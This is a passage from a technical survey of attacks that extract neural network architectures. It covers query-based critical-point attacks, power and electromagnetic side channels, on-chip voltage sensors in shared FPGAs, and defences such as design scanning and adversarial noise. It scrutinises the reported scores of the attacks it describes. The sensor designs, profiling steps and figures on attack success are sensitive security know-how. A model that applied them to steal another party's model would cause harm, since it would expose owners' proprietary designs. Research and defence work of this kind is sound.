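With 700 critical points per layer, they recovered every setting in the table. They also tested networks from earlier attacks, including a variant of LeNet-5. These networks had two convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters and 2 × 2 max pooling, and the method again recovered the architecture exactly, both from full numerical outputs and from labels alone.

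To recover the architecture, the attacker needs few queries beyond those for recovering the weights, because both calculations start from the same critical points. For one of the small networks, recovering all the weights took about 1.46 million queries and 159 seconds. The part needed for the architecture took about 214,000 of those queries and 17 seconds.

This is the most complete recovery of a convolutional architecture from answers alone, but the networks were tiny. The purpose-built network has at most three filters per layer, while AlexNet has 96 in its first layer. The method also assumes that filters are square, that every activation is ReLU, and that all convolutional layers come before the fully connected ones. It relies on earlier work to find the width of the fully connected layers, including a 2026 attack by Shen and colleagues that also does not require knowing the architecture.

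### Low precision and large networks

These attacks need very precise arithmetic because they calculate slopes from tiny differences between outputs. Liu and colleagues assume the target computes with 64-bit numbers, but many deployed networks use 32, 16 or 8 bits. With fewer bits, rounding could make zero weights look non-zero and blur the edges of the blocks that reveal the filter size.

Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, tried to make weight recovery less sensitive to rounding. Earlier attacks often used only one of the network's outputs, but a neuron that switches on changes the slopes of all the outputs in the same proportions. Combining the outputs averages out some of the error without extra queries. This improved the recovered weights most clearly for 32-bit networks. They did not try to recover the architecture, so nobody has shown that the improvement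 would help with recovering the layers.

Size is also an obstacle. Qaiss and colleagues thought such attacks did not apply to their targets, 16-bit image classifiers in which some layers are wider than the ones before. Carlini and colleagues give more reasons why the attacks don't carry over to language models. The inputs are tokens, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts, and the models use other activation functions and have components the attacks can't handle. Finding the hidden width avoids these problems because it depends only on the last layer.

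### Combining queries with physical measurements

An attacker with access to the device can look for critical points in its electromagnetic signal instead of its answers. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, used a microcontroller's signal to tell whether each ReLU was on or off. The attacker changes the input until a particular neuron switches, which locates a critical point even if the device returns only a label. This worked on a constant-time version of ReLU, without first profiling known networks.

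Coqueret and colleagues could observe each neuron separately, which let them attack larger networks than earlier label-only attacks had. They extracted a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters and a shortened version of MobileNet, which has pooling and other layers that earlier attacks could not handle. The copies gave the same label as the originals for 93.2% and 88.4% of inputs, respectively.

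Coqueret and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture. The attacker might also be able to recover it from the electromagnetic trace, since Joud and colleagues recovered layers from a microcontroller by examining such a trace. Coqueret and colleagues also cite Gao and colleagues, who trained metamodels on physical traces to predict the architecture. This method follows the same approach as Oh and colleagues' but requires a device on which the attacker can run known networks.

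## Measuring a neighbour's power use on a shared FPGA

An attacker who rents part of an FPGA can measure the power use of a neural network elsewhere on the same chip without touching the hardware or sending the network any input. In 2021, two teams (Zhang and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues) used such measurements to study architectures. They read the traces much as an attacker with a probe would, but recorded them with a small circuit inside the FPGA instead of an oscilloscope.

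### Why separated circuits share a power supply

The regions of a multi-tenant FPGA exchange no data, but current reaches all of them through the same mesh of metal, which engineers call the power distribution network. A circuit that works harder draws more current, and the voltage around it falls slightly. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *MERCURY*, model the drop as

voltage drop = current × resistance + inductance × rate of change of the current

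One part of the voltage drop depends on how much current the neighbour draws, and the other on how suddenly that current changes, so even a brief burst of multiplications affects the voltage. Separating the customers' logic does not prevent either effect, because neither needs a data connection.

Researchers first used these voltage drops to steal encryption keys. In 2018, Zhao and Suh recovered an RSA key from a neighbouring circuit, and Schellenberg and colleagues recovered an AES key.

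### Turning voltage into numbers

Logic circuits slow down when the voltage falls, so a circuit can measure the voltage by timing itself. The attacks on neural networks use two kinds of sensor.

A ring oscillator (RO) is a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. A counter records the number of flips in a fixed period, and a lower count means a lower voltage.

A time-to-digital converter (TDC) sends a signal along a chain of identical elements and records how far it has travelled after a fixed time. If the signal normally takes 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to pass each element, it will have passed 100 elements after 2,000 picoseconds. If a voltage drop slows each element to 21 picoseconds, the signal will have passed only 95 in the same time. A series of these readings forms a trace.

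Moini, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, explain that an RO must count for a long time to give a precise reading, so it misses brief changes, while a TDC gives a reading within one clock cycle. Zhang and colleagues chose ROs because an earlier comparison had found them more stable and more sensitive. Both choices make sense, because a slow sensor can follow a whole layer, which lasts for many readings, but Moini and colleagues wanted to recover pixels, which their target processed at one per clock cycle.

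On-chip sensors are less precise than laboratory equipment. In 2022, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues measured the difference in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors* by recovering weights from a binarized network whose architecture and inputs they knew. The first three weights took 400 traces with an oscilloscope and 25,000 with an on-chip time-to-digital converter (TDC). They also had to run 256 copies of the same arithmetic unit to get a clear signal. Recovering an architecture should require less precision, because a whole layer changes the voltage more, and for longer, than a single weight does.

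### Twenty ring oscillators on a ZedBoard

Zhang and colleagues put a neural network and 20 ROs on the FPGA of a ZedBoard, a development board that also has two ARM cores. They recorded the sum of the ROs' readings more than 20,000 times during each run of the network. Their attacker sees neither the network's inputs nor its outputs.

The attack depends on profiling. Zhang and colleagues recorded 30 variants of AlexNet, with filters from 1 to 13 wide, strides from 1 to 5, and between 64 and 8,192 filters per layer, and trained classifiers on the recordings. The target can belong to a different family of networks, as long as the attacker has profiled its types of layer and their settings. The attack has three steps:

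1. **Segmentation.** A classifier decides whether each reading belongs to a layer or to a boundary, the quiet wait while the ARM processor prepares the next layer. Classifying readings one at a time was only 61.83% accurate. Taking the majority verdict within a sliding window of 300 readings raised this to 96.57%.
2. **Layer type.** The attacker calculates 28 statistics for each segment, such as its trend and total energy. From these, a classifier identifies the segment as a convolutional, fully connected or pooling layer. The best classifiers made no mistakes in this test.
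3. **Hyperparameters.** Further classifiers use the same statistics to predict each of the layer's settings.

The third step depends heavily on the choice of classifier. The table compares XGBoost, which Zhang and colleagues chose for the full attack, with a random forest. Both combine many decision trees.

| Hyperparameter | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 93.33% | 71.67% |
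| Filter size | 94.28% | 57.14% |
| Number of filters | 94.85% | 31.42% |
| Stride | 96.67% | 93.33% |
| Activation function | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues compared eight classifiers on the test recordings and kept the one that did best overall. This makes the scores somewhat optimistic, because an attacker would have to choose a classifier before seeing any results for the target.

They also repeated the segmentation step under other conditions.

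| Condition | Segmentation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 sensors spread across the FPGA | 96.57% |
| One sensor | 73.17% |
| 20 sensors confined to one region | 86.63% |
| Another task running on the FPGA | 89.36% |
| Network classifying five images at once | 95.42% |

The result for confined sensors is the most relevant to a cloud, where a customer would probably have to stay within one region. But Zhang and colleagues did not report the later steps with confined sensors, so it is unclear how well the full attack would work. The percentages also don't show how many layers an attacker would miscount, because a few wrong readings in the middle of a layer may do no harm, while a missed boundary merges two layers into one.

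### Recounting the scores for whole networks

Zhang and colleagues tested the full attack on a five-layer perceptron and on versions of AlexNet and VGG16 with unusually small fully connected layers. They printed the true and recovered layer sequences for each network, so readers can check the scores. Each layer type and each hyperparameter counts as one element, but activation functions are not counted. A convolutional layer therefore has four elements (its type, filter size, number of filters and stride), a pooling layer has three and a fully connected layer has two.

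| Target | Elements | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 5 × 2 = 10 | 0 | 10/10 = 100% |
| AlexNet | 5 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 35 | 3 | 32/35 = 91.43% |
| VGG16 | 13 × 4 + 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 73 | 4 | 69/73 = 94.52% |

For AlexNet, the attack inferred 128 filters instead of 96 in the first convolutional layer, a filter width of 3 instead of 5 in the second, and a stride of 2 instead of 1 in the third. For VGG16, it inferred 512 filters instead of 256 in two layers and a stride of 2 instead of 1 in two others.

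The percentages match the ones Zhang and colleagues report, but their error counts don't. They mention four mistakes for AlexNet, which would give a score of 88.57%. For VGG16, they report seven mistakes and a score of 91.78% before a final correction, but that score corresponds to six mistakes. They also say that the scores are averages over 20 recordings and that the printed sequences are the best ones. Since the printed sequences' scores exactly equal the reported averages, either every recording scored the same or the percentages describe only the best recording.

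The attack looks more successful when scored by element than by layer. It recovered only two of AlexNet's five convolutional layers and nine of VGG16's 13 without error.

An attacker could have caught some of the remaining errors by checking the layer sizes across the whole network. Zhang and colleagues assume that a filter is at most half as wide as the layer's output. With an input 224 wide and the usual padding of 1, the two false strides in VGG16 would leave the last convolutional layers with outputs 3 wide instead of 14. The 3 × 3 filters in those layers would then be too wide under this assumption.

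The attack does not recover weights. Zhang and colleagues predicted the weights with less than 50% accuracy in a preliminary test on a binarized network with layers of three, two and two neurons. The AlexNet they recovered and retrained was less accurate than the original.

### Reading matrix sizes from the Versatile Tensor Accelerator

Tian and colleagues placed a single TDC on a Xilinx ZC706 board beside VTA, the accelerator whose schedules NNReArch alters. VTA works like a small processor, with instructions that load data, multiply matrices, do other arithmetic and store results. Matrix multiplication matters most to the attacker, because VTA uses it to compute convolutional layers.

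Tian and colleagues ran the multiplication separately and changed one matrix size at a time to learn how each affects the trace.

| Size | What it changes in the trace |
|---|---|
| Number of output channels | The spacing of the peaks, in a linear relationship |
| Number of input channels | The number of peaks |
| Number of inputs processed together | Mainly the depth of the drop from peak to valley |

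An attacker can therefore estimate all three sizes from the spacing, the number of peaks and the depth. These tests used only 4 to 16 output channels, far fewer than most layers of a real network have. Changing the input values while keeping the sizes the same made little difference to the recordings, so an attacker can average recordings of different images.

Tian and colleagues then recorded four common kinds of convolutional layer in ResNet-18. All four use 3 × 3 filters.

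| Output width | Filters | Average drop from peak to valley |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 64 | 4.72 |
| 28 | 128 | 5.07 |
| 14 | 256 | 7.88 |
| 7 | 512 | 13.30 |

These layers all need the same number of multiplications when each one's input is as deep as its output, like the pair that NNReArch disguises (the second and third in the table). An attacker who knew only that number could not tell them apart, but the drop is almost three times as large for the last layer as for the first. The drops for the first two layers are similar, so the attacker would also have to compare the patterns of their peaks.

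Each published trace averages 50 recordings of one of VTA's instruction groups, and Tian and colleagues state that the attack needs 50 runs for every group the attacker wants to capture. ResNet-18 has 307 groups on VTA, so recording all of them takes 15,350 runs. MobileNet has 210 groups and would take 10,500. If the network classified ten images a second, the attacker would need about 26 minutes for ResNet-18, which is realistic for a busy service but not for a network that runs only occasionally. The attacker must also find the same group in each run, and can do this by triggering the recording when the voltage drops clearly as VTA starts computing.

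Tian and colleagues show that instructions, layers and two whole networks produce visibly different traces, and conclude that an attacker can recover approximate layer sizes. They do not report an accuracy for any complete network. Nor do they test how often someone who didn't know the answer would get it right, or how reliably that person could assign the 307 groups to the 16 layers that VTA computes. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer stronger evidence that the attack works from start to finish, although Tian and colleagues attacked a more complex accelerator.

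### Who was first

Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as the first to reconstruct a network's architecture without physical access to the FPGA. Tian and colleagues claim that theirs is the first remote power attack to extract architectures on a multi-tenant FPGA. Neither paper cites the other.

According to the references in Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues, an early version of Zhang and colleagues' work appeared at a conference that began on 28 February 2021, ten weeks before the one where Tian and colleagues presented theirs. Tian and colleagues were probably already writing their paper by then, since it cites web pages consulted on 21 January. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the better claim to the general idea. Tian and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, the first such attack on an off-the-shelf accelerator with its own instruction set, and the earlier date of Zhang and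 colleagues' work does not contradict this.

### Recovering a list of layers from one recording

Mercury, an attack by Yan and colleagues, targets NVDLA and uses a TDC on the same model of board that Tian and colleagues used. NVDLA receives the settings for the next layer while it is still computing the current one, which blurs the boundaries between layers in the trace. Mercury therefore converts the whole trace into a list of layers without dividing it first, using the type of neural network that turns speech into text. Once the network is trained, the attacker needs only one trace from the target.

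To train it, Yan and colleagues recorded 160 networks, each with 2 to 16 randomly chosen layers. The list uses 12 labels for convolutional layers, one for each combination of four filter sizes and three numbers of filters, but only one label for all pooling layers and one for all fully connected layers. Mercury therefore recovers the order and types of the layers and the size and number of the convolutional filters, but not the number of neurons, the size of the pooling windows or the strides.

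The error rate is the number of changes needed to correct the list, divided by the length of the true list. If two of ten layers have the wrong label, the error rate is 20%. Yan and colleagues tried two designs for the attacker's network, on targets that process either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour images (CIFAR-10).

| Attacker's network | Images | Error on training recordings | Error on test recordings |
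|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | MNIST | 1% | 2% |
| Recurrent network | CIFAR-10 | 4% | 16% |
| Transformer | MNIST | 2% | 15% |
| Transformer | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 15% |

The abstract gives an error rate below 1%, but none of the test results is that low. The 2% result also depends on the attacker's recurrent network starting with exactly three convolutional layers. Using two or four raised the error to 14% or 15%.

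A more serious doubt is whether Mercury can work out an architecture it has not seen before. The researchers describe collecting about 2,700 training recordings and 200 test recordings for each network, which suggests that they tested Mercury on the same 160 networks they trained it on. If so, the test shows only that Mercury can recognise architectures it has already seen.

Yan and colleagues also moved the sensor to five other places on the FPGA. The recurrent network's error rose from 14% to 25–51%. Adding some recordings from each new position to the training data lowered it to 15–23%, so a provider gains little protection by choosing where each customer's circuit goes.

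The beginning of the trace contributed most to Mercury's predictions. Yan and colleagues suggest that much of the information is leaked when the ARM processor sends layer settings to NVDLA, before the computation. If they are right, designers should protect this transfer first, but the researchers did not test the idea.

Their criticism that Zhang and colleagues tested only individual layers is inaccurate, since Zhang's paper printed recovered sequences for three whole networks. The criticism is fairer to Tian and colleagues.

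### Working out how many neurons run at once

The FINN framework, which Lomet and colleagues studied, lets a designer choose how many neurons a layer computes at once. This choice, called folding, makes the number of neurons ambiguous, because a layer of 64 neurons that computes eight at a time takes eight rounds, and so does a layer of 32 that computes four at a time.

Meyers, Gnad and Tahoori addressed this problem in 2022 by profiling the accelerator with time-to-digital converters (TDCs) and recovering the folding first, according to the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025). Lomet and colleagues add that knowing the folding helps an attacker find the number of neurons in fully connected layers.

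Lomet and colleagues later recovered both the folding and the number of bits used for each value. They built eight versions of an accelerator for one small network, with four degrees of folding and either 4-bit or 6-bit values. Their classifiers identified these settings with more than 95% accuracy from one trace, and almost perfectly from an average of four. The board's ARM processor was running Linux at the time, which added realistic noise. The attacker already knew the network, so the experiment did not recover its architecture, but identifying these settings is useful preparation for an attack that does.

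### Attacks that recover inputs or weights instead

Many later papers about shared FPGAs assume that the attacker knows the architecture. In *Information Leakage Mitigation to Protect the Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rajabzadeh and Jahanian (2026) recovered 16-bit weights from LeNet using 20,000 to 50,000 power measurements from an on-chip sensor.

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (October 2026), Etim, Erol and Szefer reconstructed images 224 pixels wide from TDC readings. Earlier attacks of this type had recovered only small greyscale pictures, such as handwritten digits. Etim and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and how the accelerator schedules its work, and suggest that other attacks could supply this information.

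Their target computed only one filter of a first convolutional layer. They slowed it to 25 MHz, whereas cloud accelerators typically run at 100 to 300 MHz, and amplified its power use. Recording one image took about 33 minutes, so they tested only nine in the experiment on Hamming weights. For each of the six high-contrast images, at least one of their seven trained classifiers recognised the subject, but none recognised any of the three low-contrast images. In a separate experiment, software guessed the colours of some pictures from a greyscale reconstruction, so those colours are not evidence of what leaked.

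### Whether cloud customers share FPGAs

In every architecture attack described here, the researchers used a local board and controlled both the victim's circuit and the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on a ZedBoard on their own premises, although the 2025 survey describes their target as networks on cloud FPGA instances. They chose not to experiment on a production cloud, partly to avoid affecting other customers.

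Moini and colleagues tested their attack on Amazon's F1 cloud machines. They reconstructed handwritten digits with a best correlation of 72% between the original and recovered image, compared with 79% on local boards. On-chip sensors therefore work on a data centre's FPGAs. But AWS dedicates each F1 machine's FPGAs to that machine, so the researchers must have loaded both circuits themselves, and the test doesn't show that one customer can spy on another.

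As of October 2026, the smallest unit a customer could rent from Amazon was still a whole FPGA. Etim and colleagues report that Amazon gives each FPGA to one customer at a time, on both the F1 and the newer F2 machines. AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025) describes a smaller F2 machine, added in February 2025, that has one FPGA instead of the four or eight in the other sizes.

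Etim and colleagues describe multi-tenancy as something expected in the future and name no company that offers it. But they checked only Amazon's terms, so a smaller provider may already rent out parts of an FPGA. Zhang and colleagues expected providers to adopt sharing "in the near future", but five years later the largest cloud company had not.

The attack could matter even without shared cloud machines. Companies often build FPGA designs from circuit blocks bought from others, and Moini and colleagues point out that such a block could contain a hidden sensor. Separate FPGAs can also influence each other through a shared power supply unit. Giechaskiel and colleagues used this effect to send signals between boards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might also let an attacker steal models, but did not test this.

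### Scanning customers' designs

A provider can inspect each design before loading it and reject any that contains a sensor. Ring oscillators are relatively easy to find because they are loops of gates, which ordinary designs seldom contain. Zhang and colleagues report that cloud providers already check for these loops.

Scanners look for known patterns, so a new sensor design may get past them. Zhang and colleagues replaced their ring oscillators (ROs) with two published variants that avoid the loop scanners look for. Segmentation accuracy was 97.14% and 95.84% with the variants, compared with 96.57% with the original. Time-to-digital converters (TDCs) are harder to screen for because they use the same fast chains of logic as ordinary adders. Lomet and colleagues write that TDCs and misused arithmetic circuits remain hard to guard against. Providers must therefore keep updating their lists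 of forbidden patterns, and a scan that finds nothing does not prove that a design is harmless.

### Adding noise to the power supply

A provider or customer can also hide the network's activity by running extra circuits that consume power. Some proposals surround each customer's region with such circuits, called active fences. Zhang and colleagues warn that the overhead may cancel out the benefit of using an FPGA.

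Random noise is also a weak defence against an attacker who can record many runs, since averaging 100 recordings reduces the noise to about a tenth. Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023), in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, argue that machine-learning attacks can find meaningful patterns even in very noisy traces. Their defence, AIAShield, adds small changes in power use chosen to mislead the attacker's classifier, just as adversarial examples fool an image classifier. The defender doesn't know which classifier the attacker uses, so AIAShield designs the noise against a stand-in and relies on the same noise to fool other classifiers.

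AIAShield can make the recovered architecture as different as possible from the real one, or it can steer the attacker towards a specific architecture that performs badly. The first approach can backfire, because a different architecture may be just as good. The researchers cite an earlier disguise that in some cases made the stolen network 2.5% more accurate. In tests on NVDLA, AIAShield's chosen noise reduced the attacker's accuracy more than random noise did, and the defence took up less of the FPGA than the alternatives the researchers compared.

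An attacker who knows about a defence can train a classifier on protected traces. Etim and colleagues showed this with their own defence, which replaces each pixel value according to a fixed table. With the defence at its strongest setting, one attacker's classifier recognised 45.5% of the protected images, and 56.5% after retraining. The same setting cut the accuracy of the defender's own VGG-19 network from 72.4% to 2.4%. Etim and colleagues expect AIAShield to resist retraining better because it doesn't apply the same change to every input, but they have not compared the two defences.

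## How the attacks compare in access, assumptions and results

The table compares the main families of attack, using one or two examples of each.

| Attack | Access needed | Inputs | Signal observed | Profiling | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory traffic (Hua and colleagues) | Memory bus | Chosen | Addresses, commands and timing | None | 24 candidate architectures for AlexNet, nine for SqueezeNet |
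| Power of an FPGA (Gupta and colleagues) | Probe on the board | Repeated runs | Supply voltage | About 42 small networks | Layers of LeNet, with detailed tests on the first two |
| Radiation of an ARM microcontroller (Batina and colleagues) | Probe at the opened chip | Known | Electromagnetic signal and timing | Optional | Layers, neurons, activation functions and weights |
| Copying through a prediction API (Tramèr, Papernot and their colleagues) | Customer account | Chosen | Confidence values or labels | None | Parameters or a substitute model, but no layers |
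| Metamodel (Oh and colleagues) | Customer account | Chosen | Probabilities | Thousands of networks | Estimates of depth, filter size and activation function |
| Critical points (Liu and colleagues) | Customer account | Chosen very precisely | Numerical outputs or labels | None | Exact layers of tiny convolutional networks |
| Shared FPGA, ring oscillators (Zhang and colleagues) | Circuit on the same chip | Neither chosen nor known | Voltage | 30 variants of AlexNet | Layer types and hyperparameters, with errors |
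| Shared FPGA, TDC (Tian and colleagues) | Circuit on the same chip | Neither chosen nor known | Voltage | Reference traces | Approximate layer sizes |

### Inputs and practice devices

Horváth and colleagues list 16 physical attacks on architectures, 11 of which assume that the attacker knows the input values. Someone who has bought the device can usually meet this requirement, but an attacker who shares an FPGA with the victim cannot.

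Lee and colleagues note that many recent attacks on architectures need only passive measurements. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their attack does not depend on the input, because the network performs the same number of operations for every image. They ran every network on the same photograph, so they did not test this claim. Tian and colleagues varied the input values and saw little change. Zhang and colleagues' argument would fail on an accelerator that skips zeros, because it does less work for some images than for others.

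The physical attacks require more than the profiling column shows. According to Horváth and colleagues, all these attackers have a second device identical to the target. Even chips of the same model differ slightly, and Lee and colleagues describe encryption hardware whose traces varied more between chips than between keys. A neural network trained on such traces still worked across several devices, so the problem is solvable. But Zhang and colleagues describe only one ZedBoard and do not report whether their classifiers would work on a second. In a cloud, the attacker would probably have to profile on one chip and attack another.

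### Physical signals and physical access

Researchers use "physical" in two senses. Horváth and colleagues classify side channels by signal, calling power, radiation and timing physical and memory access patterns logical. Mohammadi and colleagues classify attacks by access, so a physical attacker has the device at hand, while a remote attacker works through software or a virtual environment.

The two classifications are independent. *Cache Telepathy* (2018), for example, describes a remote attack that uses a logical signal. A spy program runs on the same processor as the target network and monitors their shared cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker can infer from the cache activity how often the network multiplies matrices and how large the matrices are, which narrows down what the layers could be.

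| Signal | Attacker has the device | Attacker works from a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Batina and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues; Tian and colleagues |
| Logical | Hua and colleagues | *Cache Telepathy* |

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* uses the phrase "remote physical side-channel attacks" for attacks on shared FPGAs. The phrase is accurate because the signal is physical and the access is remote.

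Researchers disagree about whether the attack by Hua and colleagues is remote. Tian and colleagues list it with two remote attacks on multi-tenant FPGAs, while Zhang and colleagues say the attacker has complete control of the board.

The calculation by Hua and colleagues needs the address, type and time of every memory access. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, the two customers' circuits reach the memory through a shared connection, but the researchers assume that this connection is secure and do not use it. An attacker who could read another customer's addresses there would already have broken the separation between customers, whereas a voltage sensor works even when that separation holds. The attack by Hua and colleagues is therefore not a remote attack on a shared FPGA in the sense that the other two are.

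"Complete control", on the other hand, overstates the access of Hua and colleagues' attacker, who cannot see inside the accelerator. Lee and colleagues describe the attack more exactly by grouping it with attacks on off-chip components, in which the accelerator itself remains secure but the memory and the bus are exposed.

Some attacks on FPGAs need neither a probe nor a neighbouring circuit. Many boards that combine ARM processors with an FPGA have sensors that measure the current each part draws, and on some of these boards any program can read them. In *AmpereBleed* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues (not the team that used the ZedBoard) read these sensors from an ordinary program on the ARM processor while a Xilinx accelerator with an encrypted design ran on the FPGA. They trained a classifier on recordings of 39 known image-recognition networks, and it identified the running network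 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing.

This attack is remote by Mohammadi and colleagues' definition and does not depend on customers sharing an FPGA, but the attacker must get a program onto the device, for instance through a malicious update. The sensors are slow, giving one new reading every 35 milliseconds by default. Tian and colleagues' sensor took 24 million readings a second, or 840,000 in the same time. This attack can identify a network by its overall pattern of power use, but its sensors are probably too slow to distinguish the layers of a network running on a fast accelerator.

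Similar sensors also let attackers observe some memory activity without physical access. *AmpereBleed* identified the network 95.8% of the time from the current drawn by the memory chips alone. *HOMARD* (2026) describes how an unprivileged program can use the power sensors of modern ARM chips to estimate the Hamming weight of a block of data as it leaves memory. It also cites circuits inside FPGAs that have measured memory activity. These measurements can be used to recognise known networks, but they do not give the addresses that Hua and colleagues need to calculate the layers of unknown ones.

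### Square filters and small strides

Horváth and colleagues mainly criticize architecture attacks for assuming a common design, with square filters and usually a stride of 1 or 2. Most attacks also consider only odd filter widths between 1 and 11. If the target has a filter of another shape, the attacker will mistake it for a square one, and any later attempt to recover the weights may fail too.

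To see whether traces could reveal the shape, they recorded the electromagnetic signal of single convolutional layers on a Xilinx ZCU104 board. They also give formulas for the work involved. For an image of height iₕ and width i_w, a filter of height kₕ and width k_w, and a stride s, the number of filter positions C and the number of multiplications M are

C = ((i_w − k_w + 1) / s) × ((iₕ − kₕ + 1) / s)

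M = kₕ × k_w × C

These formulas leave out padding and are exact only for a stride of 1. With that stride, they give the following counts for the two pairs of filters that Horváth and colleagues compared.

| Filter (height × width) | Image | Positions | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 4 | 224 × 224 | 224 × 221 = 49,504 | 198,016 |
| 2 × 2 | 224 × 224 | 223 × 223 = 49,729 | 198,916 |
| 3 × 4 | 28 × 28 | 26 × 25 = 650 | 7,800 |
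| 4 × 3 | 28 × 28 | 25 × 26 = 650 | 7,800 |

The traces of the first pair looked almost the same apart from a slight difference in timing. That fits the counts, which differ by less than 0.5%. An attacker who expects square filters would probably read the 1 × 4 filter as 2 × 2.

The second pair has exactly equal counts, but its traces were visibly different. Horváth and colleagues do not explain why. One possible cause is that the accelerator processes the image row by row. The 3 × 4 filter would then produce 26 rows of 25 positions, and the 4 × 3 filter would produce 25 rows of 26.

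The experiment shows that a trace can contain information about shape that the counts don't, but not how reliably an attacker could use that information. The traces are averages of many recordings of isolated layers, and the researchers knew which filter had produced each one. An attacker would need reference recordings of every possible shape. With six possible heights and six possible widths, there are 36 shapes instead of six, so profiling takes six times as many recordings. If the attacker has to compare whole networks with five convolutional layers, the number of combinations grows by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776.

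Assumptions about ordinary designs also help attackers to correct mistakes. Horváth and colleagues describe a method by Maia and colleagues, who attacked graphics processors. It starts with a rough estimate of each hyperparameter and looks for the closest set of whole numbers that fit together. "Closest" means the smallest value of

sum of (final value − estimate)²

Suppose the estimates for a layer are an input 32 wide, a 3 × 3 filter, padding of 1, a stride of 1 and an output 16 wide. These are inconsistent, because a stride of 1 would give an output 32 wide. Changing the output to 32 would add 16² = 256 to the sum. Changing the stride to 2 would add only 1 and give an output of 16 after rounding down, so the method uses a stride of 2.

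### The same assumptions on shared FPGAs

Zhang and colleagues allow more strides than most of the physical attacks, so they could recognise the stride of 4 in AlexNet's first layer. But they describe each filter by a single odd width, so their classifiers would have to assign a 3 × 4 filter to one of the square sizes. The classifiers would also mislabel a layer with 32 filters, because the smallest number profiled was 64.

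Zhang and colleagues also assume, in their rule for correcting results, that the stride is never larger than the filter. This is sensible for most layers, since a larger stride skips part of the input, but the standard ResNet networks use 1 × 1 filters with a stride of 2 on some of their bypass paths. They also left connections that skip layers to future work, so their attack could at best list ResNet's layers, without the connections that distinguish the design.

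Tian and colleagues read three matrix sizes from the trace, but none of them is the height or width of the filter. All four ResNet-18 layers they compared have 3 × 3 filters, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker could tell a 3 × 3 filter from a 5 × 5 one. The attacker can compare the trace with reference traces of known networks, but then has to assume that the target is one of those networks or close to one.

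The shared-FPGA attacks therefore depend on common designs at least as much as the physical ones do. This may matter more for them, though no one has tested it, because an on-chip sensor gives a coarser signal than a laboratory probe and might miss a timing difference as small as the one between the 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 filters.

### Six kinds of score

The results of these attacks look comparable because many of them are percentages, but the numbers measure different things.

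| Attack | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 24 candidates for AlexNet | How many architectures fit the observations |
| *Cache Telepathy* | From over 10³⁵ candidates for VGG to 16 | How far the attack narrows the search |
| Zhang and colleagues | 91.43% for AlexNet | Share of layer types and hyperparameters that are right |
| Yan and colleagues (Mercury) | 2% to 16% error | Share of the layer list that needs correcting |
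| *AmpereBleed* | 99.7% | How often the attacker picks the right network from 39 |
| Batina and colleagues | 60.87% against 60.9% | How well the copy does the original's task |

The choice of measure can greatly change how accurate an attack appears. One of Hua and colleagues' false candidates for AlexNet differs from the real network only in the first layer's padding and in the pooling that follows, which has a 4 × 4 window instead of 3 × 3. Zhang and colleagues do not count padding, so under their system this candidate would have one error among 35 elements if its fully connected layers are right. It would score 97.14%, compared with the 91.43% they report for their own attack.

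A stricter measure is whether the attacker recovers the true architecture. Zhang and colleagues' best printed answer for AlexNet is wrong. Hua and colleagues' list contains the right answer, but a random choice from it would be correct only one time in 24. The two tests used different versions of AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues' version has 384 filters in its fifth convolutional layer, where Hua and colleagues' has 256, and its fully connected layers are much smaller. Zhang and colleagues' attacker sees neither the inputs nor any memory address, so it would be unfair to call their attack worse.

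Element scores also give every mistake the same weight. Reading 96 filters as 128 lowers the score by as much as reading them as 8,192, although the first mistake would do far less harm to someone who wants to reuse the design.

The size of a search reduction depends on the starting count. *Cache Telepathy* starts with more than 10³⁵ possible architectures for VGG, while Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 5.4 × 10¹² for VGG16. An attack that leaves 16 candidates reduces the search by a factor of more than 6 × 10³³ from the first figure and about 3 × 10¹¹ from the second, but the attacker has the same 16 networks to try in both cases. The number of remaining candidates is therefore the useful figure, though it also depends on what the researchers excluded in advance. A list that allows only square filters is shorter than one that allows any shape, but it won't include the target network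 if that network's filters aren't square.

Picking a network from a known list is easier than working out an unfamiliar one. The classifier in *AmpereBleed* can only choose among 39 known networks, so it would label a company's own design as whichever of them it most resembled. The 99.7% accuracy is therefore strong evidence that an attacker can recognise a standard network, but it provides no evidence about recovering a new one.

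A recovered network's accuracy shows whether its architecture is correct only if the attacker has also recovered the weights, as Batina and colleagues did. If the attacker trains the network from scratch, a wrong architecture can match or exceed the accuracy of the right one, as three of Hua and colleagues' incorrect candidates did.

### Retraining a stolen AlexNet

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a mostly correct architecture is useful. They trained the original AlexNet and their recovered version on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images per class. Both networks went through the data 150 times. The table shows how often the correct class was each network's first choice (top-1) or among its first five (top-5).

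| Network | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AlexNet | 31% | 57% |
| Recovered AlexNet | 24% | 55% |
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 2.5% |

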